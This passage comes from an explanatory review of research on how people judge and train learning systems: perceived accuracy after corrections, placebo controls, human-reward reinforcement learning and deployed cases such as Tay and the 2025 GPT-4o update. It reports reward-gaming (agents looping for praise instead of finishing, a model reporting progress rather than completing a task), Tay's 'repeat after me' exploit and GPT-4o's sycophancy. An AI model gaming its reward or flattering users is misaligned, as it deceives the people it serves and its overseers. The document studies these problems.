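With text, perceived accuracy rose in every group, including the one that gave no feedback. The amount of feedback had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or trust in either text experiment.

In the first text experiment, everyone saw the passages in the same order, so perceived accuracy could have risen because the errors in the last round were less glaring. Honeycutt and colleagues varied the order in the second experiment, and perceived accuracy still rose, so they conclude that the order was not the cause. It was probably part of the cause, however, since the rise accounted for only about a quarter as much of the variation once the order varied. The switch from crowdworkers to students could also have contributed to this smaller effect.

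This drift would mislead a company that asked users to rate a model before and after an update. Users might report an improvement or a decline that they would have reported even without the update. The company could allow for this by also surveying users whose model had not changed.

### Why faces and text gave opposite results

Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the tasks were. Whether a photograph contains a face is a matter of fact, so errors are clear and correcting them feels like fixing a faulty machine. Which five words best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program to choose words as the user would. People may also come to accept the program's reasoning as they see more of it.

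The results fit only part of this explanation. Participants in the text experiments rated the accuracy of verdicts that were as objective as those about the faces, because none of the passages was ambiguous. Perceived accuracy also rose among people who didn't believe they were teaching the program anything, so a feeling of shaping it can't explain every increase. These people could still have got used to the program's reasoning.

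The tasks differed in several other ways:

- **Explanations:** The text program showed the words behind each verdict. The boxes around faces were part of the answer and gave no reason for it.
- **Number of errors:** Participants saw 18 errors with faces and 9 with text, so the face task gave them twice as many chances to get annoyed.
- **Predictable mistakes:** A reader might have worked out that the text program misunderstood "hardware" and then thought of its errors as one known fault. The errors with faces had no such pattern to discover.

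Explanations seem the most plausible of these. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) studied what happens when an update changes a model's explanations. The changes didn't affect how readily people followed the model's recommendations, but they could alter people's trust and satisfaction by changing how accurate the model seemed and how well its explanations matched what people already knew. How accurate a model seems can therefore depend on its explanations as well as its answers.

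*It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023) is consistent with the subjectivity explanation but doesn't settle the matter. People estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. When the model was highly accurate, the trust they reported rose during the task. Estimating a prison term takes more judgement than deciding whether a face is present, but this model also gave explanations, and the study measured trust rather than perceived accuracy.

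Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity on its own and that the explanations may have contributed. A better test would give everyone the same passages but show the five words to only some participants. Within each group, some would correct the verdicts and others would do something more subjective, such as rating how well the passages were written. If perceived accuracy rose only for people who saw the words, the explanations would be the likely cause.

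### Seeing results change after each edit

In the experiments with faces and text, people waited for a supposed update and then saw a new batch of examples. Many interactive systems show the effect of an edit immediately, which may be more persuasive.

Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015), in *Hypothetical Recommendation*, tested this with film recommendations. Participants copied their old film ratings from a service such as Netflix and rated the resulting recommendations. They then added, deleted or re-rated films in their profiles and rated a new set of recommendations. One group saw the recommendations change after each edit, while the other edited without seeing the effects.

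People who saw live results rated the recommendations as 16 per cent more accurate after editing. The measured error, the average gap between the rating the system predicted and the one the person gave, had not changed overall. People without live results reported practically no improvement.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The rise has a p-value of 0.075, above the usual threshold, and Schaffer and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether the two groups differed. The analysis covers only 129 of the more than 300 people who started the study, mainly because many of the others made too few edits. The remaining participants were the more committed editors, and they may have had more reason to believe their work had helped.

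Live results may also have helped people choose better edits. Among those whose recommendations had started out poor, each deletion reduced the error by more than 4 per cent on average when people could see the results, though this estimate comes from only 21 people. Deletions didn't help people who couldn't see the results. Schaffer and colleagues think that participants noticed a bad recommendation, used the display to trace it to a film in their profile, and removed that film. Most edits were less useful. Participants re-rated films about twice as often as they added new ones, but re-rating didn't reduce the error, probably because most of the new ratings were within a point of the old ones.

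The YourNews study found a similar mismatch. Its users slightly preferred the editable profiles, although these gave them worse recommendations. Neither study is large, but in both, people thought their own edits helped more than the measurements showed.

### Controls that do nothing

A stricter test is to give people a control that has no relevant effect and see whether they notice. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues studied settings for social media feeds and found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't do what people expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random. This is worrying for anyone who relies on complaints to find faults, because users who blame themselves have no reason to report a broken control.

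Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on satisfaction again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, with 762 people from a random sample of American households, and found that it was about one point on a seven-point scale. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that divided the posts into random batches. Others had no slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads.

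This time the controls made hardly any difference to satisfaction. The largest gap between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and it involved the working slider. A follow-up with 123 regular Twitter users also found little effect. The effect may have been larger in 2018 because the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a non-working slider brought up new posts. In the newer study, people could see more posts by scrolling.

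Only about 30 per cent of those who had a slider used it, which limited its effect on the whole group. Among those who did, the random slider seems to have raised the chance of feeling in control from about 8 to 12 per cent, and the estimate for the working slider was no higher. So people apparently couldn't tell the two apart, at least in a minute of browsing. But participants chose whether to use a slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that Hsu and colleagues couldn't fully allow for.

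Hsu and colleagues tested four explanations for why such a control might please people. The results fitted the idea that people expect the setting to improve the feed and then judge the feed more favourably. The satisfaction of clicking something didn't explain the effect, since the swap button had little effect. A random feed didn't please people more by itself either. Just having a slider made the Twitter users feel more in control, but those who left it alone were no more satisfied.

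Having a choice may also not be enough to make people feel in control. For *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. The experiments used choices such as picking a lottery ticket, where people may know that the options are equivalent, whereas a user who moves a slider or corrects a recommender has been led to expect a result.

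### Preferring a model that one can adjust

People may like being able to change a model without believing that their changes improve it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well high school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own. They knew the model was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

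In the first study, which had 288 participants, only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. This rose to 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and to 73 per cent when they could overrule half of the forecasts completely. A second study with 816 people varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model |
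|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 points | 68% |
| Up to 5 points | 71% |
| Up to 10 points | 71% |

People found being able to adjust the forecasts by 2 points almost as attractive as being able to adjust them by 10, even though 2 points is a trivial change to forecasts that are off by 17.5 on average. On average, those who could adjust by 10 points changed the forecasts by only 5, and those who could adjust by 2 changed them by only 1.33.

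The model learned nothing from these adjustments, but being able to make them still improved people's opinion of it. In a third study, people who had adjusted forecasts in the first round had more confidence in the model, relative to their confidence in themselves, than people who had only watched it work. Afterwards, 30 per cent of those who had made adjustments chose to use the model without any, compared with 12 per cent of those who had only watched. Part of this difference may be because the people who only watched never made forecasts of their own and so didn't find out how badly they would have done.

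Adjusting forecasts raised people's opinion of a model, but correcting face detections lowered it. The most likely reason is that participants correcting detections could see each misplaced box as they fixed it, while those adjusting forecasts didn't know the students' real scores and so had no particular error to remember. Chatbot users face both situations. They can see immediately that a reply is in the wrong language, but they may never find out that a plausible medical answer was wrong.

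The adjustments didn't do much for accuracy. In the second round of the third study, people who adjusted forecasts by up to 10 points were wrong by 17.9 points on average, about the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). People who could adjust freely did worse, at 20.3. Participants had chosen their own methods, so the groups may have differed in skill. Dietvorst and colleagues recommend allowing small adjustments because people who rejected the model and relied on their own forecasts were wrong by 24.5 points. This is sensible advice for getting people to use a good model. Given these results, though, a product's popularity among people who can correct it is weak evidence that their corrections have improved it.

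### Better models with new errors

A user can be worse off after a real improvement if the new model makes mistakes where the old one didn't. Suppose a spam filter classifies 80 of 100 messages correctly, and two possible updates would each raise this to 85:

| | Old errors fixed | New errors made | Correct | Old correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 7 | 2 | 85 | 78 of 80 |
| Update B | 11 | 6 | 85 | 74 of 80 |

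A user who has worked with the old filter knows roughly which messages it handles well and has probably stopped checking them. Update B introduces three times as many errors among those messages. She is likely to miss these errors at first and may lose confidence in the whole filter once she finds them.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible when it fits what users have learned from experience with the earlier model. They examined three high-stakes classification tasks and found that standard learning algorithms don't produce compatible updates. They then changed the quantity that retraining tries to minimise, which in simplified form becomes:

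ordinary error + λ × errors on cases that the old model got right

When λ is zero, the model is trained as usual. A higher λ makes the new model less likely to get cases wrong that the old model got right, but it can somewhat reduce accuracy. Developers can choose λ to suit the task, and Bansal and colleagues report that updates can be more compatible and still accurate.

Compatibility is especially important in interactive learning because the model may change after every correction. A designer using Crayons could see on the screen when a correction had made the model misclassify another part of the image, but someone correcting an email filter wouldn't see a new error until a message that triggered it arrived.

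### How many outputs a user would have to check

Even a careful, unbiased user would need to see a great many outputs to notice a modest improvement. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent. A user checks n outputs from the old version and n different ones from the new version. She wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, and at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The standard formula is:

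n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent that she asked for. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the difference she is trying to detect. This gives:

n = 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 900

She would have to check about 900 outputs from each version, or 1,800 in total. The participants in the 2020 face experiment took about 14 minutes over 90 images, so at their pace this would take more than four and a half hours. Each round in the experiments had only 30 images or 15 passages. With numbers that small, the better version often looks no better:

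| Outputs checked from each version | New version looks better | They tie | New version looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| 15 | 55% | 18% | 27% |

This assumes she counted every error correctly. People who rely on memory, as Honeycutt and colleagues' participants did when estimating accuracy, would do worse.

Larger changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent takes about 59 outputs from each version, about twice the 30 that participants saw in each round. It is therefore unsurprising that people in the 2020 experiment noticed changes of that size, especially as the researchers had removed chance variation. But a single correction rarely changes a model's accuracy by close to 20 points, and updates in interactive learning are meant to be small, so a user could receive dozens of slight improvements or declines without being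 able to detect any one of them.

Comparing both versions on the same examples makes the task far more manageable. Most outputs will be identical, and the user needs to look only at those that changed. With two categories, every change either fixes an error or creates one, and the formula becomes:

n = 7.84 × (share of outputs that changed − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05²

| | Outputs that changed | Examples to run through both versions | Changed outputs to check |
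|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 9% | About 275 | About 25 |
| Update B | 17% | About 525 | About 90 |

A computer can run hundreds of emails through both filters in moments, and a person could check 25 changed results in a few minutes. Update A takes less checking because it makes fewer new errors, so the benefit of a compatible update is also easier to see. But the examples must be a fair sample of the user's email, not mainly messages she has already corrected.

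### Displays that might help

The calculation is a reason to show users what changed and let them compare old and new outputs side by side without knowing which is which. None of these experiments tested whether people judge updates more accurately with such a display. The closest evidence comes from CueFlik, where a history of earlier models helped people train better ones, but that result doesn't show how often they correctly recognised the better of two versions.

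A running count of errors would be simpler still. In the face experiments, participants marked every image as right or wrong, so the program could have shown them how many errors they had found in each round, but the instructions asked them to estimate without counting. A count would probably have corrected the false impression of decline, because it would have shown six errors in every round. A count wouldn't overcome the chance variation in small samples, and nobody in these studies tested one.

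Researchers have tested other displays, with less encouraging results. In Schaffer and colleagues' study, live results made people more confident but didn't make their recommendations more accurate overall, though live results may have helped some people find harmful entries. A score from a small development set can rise while held-out performance stays flat, as happened with Wu and colleagues' participants. A score from a hidden test set, shown with its margin of error, should be more reliable, as long as users don't see it so often that they start tuning the model to it, but the experiments covered here didn't test such a display on users.

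Judging by the first of the 2026 experiments, a notice that the model has been learning seems to make little difference to how accurate users think it is, though many participants may not have believed the notice. An honest notice would still be useful because it could tell the user whether her correction was only a repair or had changed a personal or shared model.

Explanations are harder to assess. Kulesza and colleagues found that they help people understand a model, and Honeycutt and colleagues recommend them to align trust with performance. But Wang and Yin's results suggest that a new explanation can by itself make a model seem more or less accurate. Before relying on explanations to reveal an update's effects, a designer would need to test them with both real and sham updates and check that people report an improvement only when there has been one.

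In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues also proposed warning users when they have spent disproportionate time on a system's errors, so that they can take that into account, but didn't test the warning. It might help people who correct obvious mistakes, but it wouldn't help someone who overrates her own edits. These two biases work in opposite directions, so a designer would need to know which one users had before trying to correct it.

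## Experiments in which people teach with reward and punishment

A user can also train a model by rating what it does, without supplying the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Usually a programmer writes a rule that computes the reward, but in studies of human teaching, a person watches the agent and gives the reward live, for example by pressing one key for praise and another for punishment.

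A rating provides less information than a correction. Suppose an agent can move in four directions, only one of which is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A correction identifies the right direction, which provides two bits of information. A rating of "wrong" rules out only one direction, and a right-or-wrong rating provides about 0.8 bits on average. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an intermediate kind of feedback, in which the teacher indicates only whether the agent should have done more or less of something, such as steering.

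Ratings also arrive late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. The robot in the study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made another 6 to 24 decisions before a rating came in. The advantage of ratings is that people can judge behaviour they couldn't produce or describe.

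### Teaching a simulated cook

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a video-game character called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use them on one another. Participants could send her a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The instructions called these rewards feedback and said participants couldn't tell Sophie what to do. Participants trained her for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task she then completed alone. All but one of them succeeded in teaching her the task.

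On average, 69.8 per cent of a participant's reward signals were positive. Most participants already gave more reward than punishment in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her progress doesn't explain the imbalance.

Many participants also used reward to point to what Sophie should do next. Eight of them gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object she had just used. The clearest cases were rewards for an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf. No correct step in the recipe leaves either one there, so praising it only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such hints. The program could only treat the praise as a reward for whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning towards the shelf.

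These participants weren't clearly breaking the instructions, which ruled out commands but also said that clicking on an object told Sophie "this is what I'm talking about". That phrase could easily refer to the next step.

Many people stopped clicking on objects because it didn't seem to work, and the program did in fact ignore which object they had clicked. Unlike the people who used the random Twitter slider, Sophie's teachers had plenty of time and expected something specific, so they could see when she failed to pick up the bowl.

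In their 2008 article *Teachable Robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal describe a new version that let people give guidance about the next action separately from feedback on the last one. Amershi and colleagues report that this significantly improved Sophie's learning. In a summary of the article, MacQuarrie (2012) writes that Sophie needed 39 per cent fewer actions. That figure matches the result for a single expert trainer, and the reduction for ordinary players was 55 per cent.

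Further versions tested whether people had favoured praise because they wanted to encourage Sophie or because punishment seemed useless, since she didn't visibly react to it. MacQuarrie reports that positive and negative rewards evened out once people could also reward Sophie herself. When she responded to punishment by undoing her last action, people felt less ignored and she learned faster. Both explanations are probably partly right.

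People also give guidance in other kinds of teaching. *How people talk when teaching a robot* (2008) found that people spoke before an action, while the robot was signalling what it intended to do, and after it finished. Amershi and colleagues also describe a 2011 study by Kaochar and colleagues in which people taught a simulated drone by demonstration, examples or feedback. Nobody used feedback alone, and people generally used it after trying the other methods.

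### A robot that asks too many questions

If ratings give so little information, the learner could ask for what it needs. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) tested this with 24 people and a humanoid robot called Simon. Participants arranged two paper shapes on a table and told Simon whether the pair was an example of a concept. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle of any size above a square of any size and colour.

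Each pair has six features: the colour, shape and size of the top piece, and the same for the bottom piece. After one example of a house, Simon still has to work out which of the six matter, so 2⁶ = 64 possibilities remain. A question such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" is most useful when either answer would rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. Six ideal questions would therefore be enough. A teacher who chooses examples without knowing what Simon has already ruled out may need many more than six.

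Every participant taught four versions of the robot Simon, which asked a question after every example, only under certain conditions, only when the teacher invited one, or never. The three versions that asked questions reached higher final accuracy and needed fewer examples. Participants also preferred them to the version that never asked, and found them more intelligent and easier to teach.

But people found the constant questions annoying and unbalanced. Amershi and colleagues report that some participants said the questions made them "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. Teachers in that state can still answer questions, but they are less likely to notice that Simon has learned the concept wrongly, or to think of an example it hasn't asked about. The results support having robots ask questions, as long as the teacher has some control over when they do.

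### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

The preference for praise can stop an agent from finishing its task. In a made-up example, an agent is five steps from a goal, and the task ends when it gets there. Its user gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back.

| Behaviour | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Step forward and back repeatedly | 40 | 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10 |

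An agent that maximises total reward will never finish the task, because finishing ends the reward. A bonus at the goal wouldn't help, however large, since the agent can always collect more by delaying. To prevent this, the user would have to punish each step back at least as heavily as she rewards each step forward.

How an agent behaves here depends on its discount factor, γ, which sets how much future reward counts. A reward expected n steps from now counts for γⁿ of its face value. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when γ is 1, all future rewards count equally. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal. Finishing earns 1. Stepping back and forth for ever is worth:

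−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) ÷ (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Finish now | Step back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards, +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it always steps forward and reaches the goal. When γ is above about 0.82, it takes four steps forward and then goes back and forth just short of the goal.

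Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), called such loops "positive circuits" and tested whether real users create them. They first looked at older experiments in which 46 people had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one had given more positive than negative reward in total, including eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

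Knox and Stone then trained new agents on models of 19 trainers' ratings from the car task. With γ at 1, all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible performance, although many had driven well at first. Yet each collected more predicted human reward than the agent trained on the same ratings with γ at 0. The five agents the researchers watched all drove in loops. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone distinguish the learning objective, which the agent maximises, from the task objective, which the user has in mind. These agents got worse at the task objective as they improved on the learning objective, which can also happen to models that learn to get high scores from their grader.

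The 19 people had trained agents with γ at 0, and they might have rated a far-sighted agent differently. So Knox and Stone ran a live experiment in which 42 people trained a simulated robot to cross a 30-square grid. Each person's robot learned with one of five discount factors during training. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, the drop was significant at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and 1 (p = 0.0006), but not at 0.7.

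Some people adapted by punishing more, and one reported that only the punishment key worked, but this was rarely enough to prevent loops in which the agent gained net reward. The ratings of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one such loop, as did those of half the people who had given mostly punishment. The groups had only seven to ten people each, and Knox and Stone warn that different instructions or key values might change the results.

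### What a short-sighted agent gives up

Setting γ to 0 avoids the trap, but the agent then learns only which action the user liked in each place, not where those actions were leading. If something blocks the usual route, the agent has no basis for finding another, and it depends on the user having rated every situation it might meet.

Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, repeated the grid experiment, but sent the robot straight back to the start when it reached the goal and kept counting the rewards that followed. In the five-step example, walking to the goal repeatedly would earn 40 in 40 steps, while stepping back and forth would earn 10. Far-sighted robots (γ = 0.99) now learned the task about as well as short-sighted ones.

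Knox and Stone then gave the successfully trained robots two tests. In the first, each robot started from ten squares away from the best route. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten, and the success rate was lower for more short-sighted robots. In the second, an obstacle blocked the best route just before the goal:

| Discount factor | Robots that found another way |
|---|---|
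| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |

Some of this advantage may arise because robots with different discount factors may have visited different squares during training. But even a short-sighted robot that had learned the route perfectly couldn't get round a single obstacle.

The solution also relied on the task being tiny. The program could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times between moves. When Knox and Stone used a method better suited to large tasks, which concentrates on places near the robot, the median number of steps to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. Praise seems to have caused the problem again. The robot stayed near squares it had already visited because people's rewards had given them higher values than distant squares, which were still at zero.

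### The same step, praised or punished

Both kinds of agent are built on the assumption that a rating describes the action itself. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that a rating also depends on what the learner did before. They asked crowdworkers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The crowdworkers rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

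The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds it was "bad" (it walked through the green squares), "alright" (it avoided them but took a detour) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the detour. These were the ratings of its first step in that round:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
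| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Each rating makes sense to the person giving it, but the ratings contradict each other if a program treats them as fixed facts about actions.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose treating a rating as an estimate of what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

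advantage = value of this action − value of what the learner usually does

If the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10, the detour has an advantage of +6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright one and −4 for a good one. People may also praise less as a learner improves because an action has no advantage once the learner usually does it. Earlier studies had found such a decline, though tiredness could also explain it. Sophie's teachers instead gave more and more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they realised that the rewards were working.

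Participants' ratings of the dog fit the formula only roughly. Under the formula, the third round of the same detour should have earned a rating of about zero, but participants punished it. They may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored their earlier ratings, or they may have been judging its path partly against the route they wanted.

COACH, the learning method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, makes an action more likely after any positive rating and less likely after any negative one. They compared it with TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone that predicts the rating for each action and picks the action with the highest. In one test with TAMER, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer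 gave it a single reward for this, it drove off. The reward was lower than the rating TAMER had predicted for staying still, so TAMER lowered its prediction, which left driving forward with the higher predicted rating.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which strategies COACH was designed to use. MacGlashan and colleagues also proved that COACH settles on behaviour that it can't improve by small changes, provided that ratings follow the advantage formula. People may depart from that formula, as the dog's trainers seem to have done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

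### Reward as a message

The users who created reward loops may have been teaching sensibly for a different kind of learner. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues compare two ways to learn from a reward. If an owner gives her dog a biscuit for each step along the path to the house, a dog that maximises biscuits will run up and down the path for ever, while a dog that takes each biscuit to mean "that was right" will walk into the house.

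Ho and colleagues describe the second learner mathematically. It considers every behaviour the teacher might want and asks how likely her ratings would be in each case:

probability of a target behaviour ∝ prior probability × likelihood of each rating if that were the target

In the five-step example, ratings of +1 for every step forward and −0.5 for every step back fit the target "always go forward" very well. This learner uses the ratings to work out which action to take and does not try to accumulate them, so it reaches the goal from the same ratings that trap a far-sighted reward maximiser.

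The researchers used profitable loops to test whether teachers think of rewards as incentives or as messages. Only a teacher who thinks of them as incentives has a reason to avoid creating loops, or to remove them once a learner exploits them. People strongly tended to use rewards as messages across three sets of experiments, including the last, in which they taught live programs of both kinds and could see how each one responded. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that causes the recipient no loss to work as well as one that does, as long as it conveys the message.

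If ratings are messages, a program has to interpret them. The simplest version of Ho's learner treats praise as meaning "correct", but people praised some of the virtual dogs for a detour that was only better than what the dogs had done before. A learner that took this praise to mean "correct" would keep taking the detour. To avoid that, it would have to allow for the possibility that praise might mean "better", and keep track of what the teacher has seen it do.

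### From grid worlds to chatbots

These tasks differ a lot from rating a chatbot with a thumbs-up. Participants each taught their own agent, knew they were teaching it, worked towards a goal the researchers had set, and could usually watch the agent change within minutes. A chatbot user rates an occasional reply, often without thinking of it as teaching. Any training on that rating happens later and combines it with other people's ratings, so the user can't see that praise isn't working and switch to punishment, as some of the robot trainers did.

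The findings about loops apply only where training adds up rewards over many steps. If a company scores each reply separately, a general tendency to give praise does little harm, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change which reply scores best. The risk is greater for a language model that receives approval during long tasks. If the approval stops when the task ends, the model could get more total reward by reporting progress than by finishing. This follows from adding up the rewards, but none of these experiments tested it on a language model.

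The finding that people judge a learner against its past behaviour probably applies best to chatbots, since Chatbot Arena's voters also grew harsher towards unchanged models. Two users could give the same reply opposite ratings only because one is used to a weaker chatbot. Side-by-side comparisons would avoid much of this problem.

The use of reward as guidance is harder to transfer to chatbots, because Sophie's teachers had no other way to say "pick up the bowl", whereas a chatbot user can type what she wants. But a rating button still gives her only one signal for several purposes. A thumbs-down could mean that the reply was false, that it was worse than usual, or that she wants a shorter one next time, and each calls for a different change to the model.

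## What happened when deployed products learned from their users

Companies retrain their products on feedback from far more people than any experiment includes, but the effects are harder to find out. An update usually combines several changes and reaches every user at once, which leaves no comparison group, and the company chooses what to disclose afterwards. Outside researchers have worked around these limits on YouTube, by randomly assigning people to different feedback buttons, and with chatbots, by looking for corrections in conversations that some users agreed to share.

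### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that many of the worst of Tay's 96,000 or so tweets were copies, because Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to after the words "repeat after me". Echoing a sentence doesn't require any change to a model, personal or shared, so the copied tweets don't support the claim, often made and repeated in the article's title, that Tay learned bigotry from its users.

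Tay made other remarks without being told what to say. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". Tay may have absorbed such language from trolls, as an account in the AI Incident Database infers. Microsoft told reporters that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). But Microsoft had also built Tay from public data, and a program trained on enough text from the internet could produce such a sentence without trolls. Without a record of how the model changed that day, Tay is poor evidence about learning from users.

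### The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as making answers look better to the people judging them without improving the answers.

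Users had rated ChatGPT's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as part of ordinary use, and OpenAI used these ratings in the update to train a shared model. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI describes this stage of training roughly as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes responses to it.
2. Several reward signals score each response. They cover such things as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
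3. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs data. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the total is:

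reward = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × users' ratings

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose the update contains two changes, each shifting 0.2 of the weight towards what users like. The candid reply stays ahead after either change alone, but the flattering reply overtakes it when both are combined. A team that tested the changes one at a time would approve both. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and it reports that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually.

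### Why the tests passed

Before OpenAI released the update, automatic tests of the model's ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so they weren't designed to catch flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test to compare how users responded to the new version, and the small number who got it seemed to like it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

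OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward had trained the model to earn those same ratings. Testing on new users and conversations protects against overfitting to particular examples, but not against a faulty measure, because people who reward flattery in the training data will probably reward it in the test too. Picking the most popular of several candidate models would then favour the most flattering one.

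By OpenAI's account, expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources remember a more specific warning from a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate people and to prolong conversations. Employees say the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

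The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users quickly complained about the flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

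Users hated a model that the A/B testers had liked. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A single compliment is pleasant, and a user may need to see several undeserved ones before she stops believing them. The complaints revealed a real fault, but they didn't show how many people minded it, because they came from the most vocal users, who aren't a random sample any more than the people who click on thumbs are.

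### How much the thumbs data contributed

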